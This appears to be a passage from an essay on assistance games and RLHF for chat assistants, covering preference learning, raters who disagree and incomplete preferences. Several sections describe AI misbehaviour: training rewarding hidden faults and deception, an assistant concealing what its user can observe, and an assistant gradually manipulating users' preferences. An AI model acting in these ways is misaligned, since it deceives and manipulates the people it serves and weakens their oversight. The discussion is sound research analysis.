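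More data won't help if it comes from people who don't yet know what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that helps someone who is still learning which of several options they like. Suppose a newcomer to a city eats at a different restaurant every night for a week. A model that assumes the newcomer's preferences are settled infers that they like all seven about equally, when they are trying to find a favourite. People often come to a general assistant at this stage, for example when choosing a career or a medical treatment.

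*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, presented in 2026 by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues including Russell, studies a person and an assistant who interact many times, with the assistant seeing only the person's actions. The researchers give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this repeated game. They measure success by how far the pair falls short of the best joint strategy it could have followed. Repetition could help with a problem in pragmatic robots, which had to interpret strangers correctly at the first attempt.

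### Mistakes nobody sees

A person can see a robot hand reaching for the wrong cup, but a user who asks an assistant for a computer program may not find a fault in it for a year, if ever. The user's initial satisfaction is evidence of how the program looks, and an assistant that takes it as evidence that the program works will draw the wrong conclusion.

RLHF makes this worse because the reward depends on what raters can see. If a program with a hidden fault gets the same rating as a sound one and takes less effort to write, training favours the faulty one. Laidlaw and colleagues cite studies finding that such feedback can encourage deception and manipulation. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants, so even a well-hidden fault lowers it. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training coding assistants on tests that the simulated user can't see, which would give the assistant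 a reason to look for faults the user would miss.

This is a good answer for programs, where someone can write the tests. It is harder to apply to advice about a marriage or an investment, since the developer would need to know the right result to score the advice.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2025) proves that even an assistant with exactly the right aim must sometimes interfere with what the person can observe. One reason is to learn the person's preferences. For example, an assistant might hide the prices of two flights to find out which airline its user likes better. This reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences, which is a point in favour of chatbots. But a user who discovers that the assistant has hidden something can't easily tell whether its motive was helpful or harmful.

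### Many users at once

A chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, rather than one driver like a wheelchair, but the number of users is not a problem in itself. AssistanceZero trained on many houses and then inferred which one each player was building. A chatbot could likewise start each conversation with a broad belief about what the user wants and narrow it as they talk. Everyone's past conversations would help set the starting probabilities.

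RLHF usually combines the judgements of many raters into one score, which loses the disagreement between them. In the earlier example, the reward model learns that a single page is the better way to shorten a report, even though 40 per cent of users want a light trim. *The Specification Trap* objects that this averaging suppresses minority values. A belief over objectives would at least record that there are two kinds of user.

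Even if an assistant learned everyone's preferences perfectly, it would still need a way to decide how much each person's should count when they conflict. For example, a meeting time might suit the assistant's owner but ruin a colleague's evening. Russell lists this among the open problems, along with how to treat the preferences of people who wish others harm. Robotics research offers little help because most of its experiments involved one person whose wishes affected nobody else.

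*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* suggests strict priorities for some of these conflicts. The machine first compares its options by whether they obey the most important instruction, such as an order to shut down, and considers the task only to break ties. An option that obeys and scores 3 on the task beats one that disobeys and scores a million. The same scheme could put a developer's instructions above a user's. This works when someone has the authority to set the order, but it would not help two colleagues with equal standing.

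### Whether there is an objective to find

All these replies assume that each person has an objective, even if it is hard to discover. *The Specification Trap* rejects this assumption, following Isaiah Berlin. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes must either be equal or one must be better, but neither may be true of some pairs.

Suppose someone can't choose between a career in music and one in law. If they valued the two exactly equally, an extra £100 a year in law would decide it. For most people it wouldn't, which suggests that they don't rank the careers at all, even as equals.

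Current training methods hide such cases. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, but left those comparisons out of the data. Forcing raters to choose can be worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that people who must choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the machine, because they may choose differently on different days. As in the off-switch game, a machine has less reason to defer to someone whose choices look unreliable. A person could therefore lose some control over the machine just because their values, though deep, conflict.

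The paper's remedy is to let preferences be incomplete. One way to represent this is to give a person several utility functions and count music as better than law only if all of them rank it higher. When their rankings conflict, the machine records that the person has no preference between music and law, instead of inferring that the two are equally good.

*The Specification Trap* replies that this only postpones the difficulty. The machine still has to act, and picking one of the unranked options means weighting the values after all. It could leave every such choice to the person, but that is impractical for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. This is a fair objection to full automation, but a much less serious one for an assistant that can recognise the few choices of this kind that matter, such as the one between music and law, and leave those to its user.

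Preferences can also change because of the assistant. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035, and warns that the machine might gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. An assistant that someone consults every day for ten years has far more opportunity to do this than a robot arm has during a four-second reach. Its estimate of what the person wants could become more accurate each year simply because the person had come to want what it usually offers.
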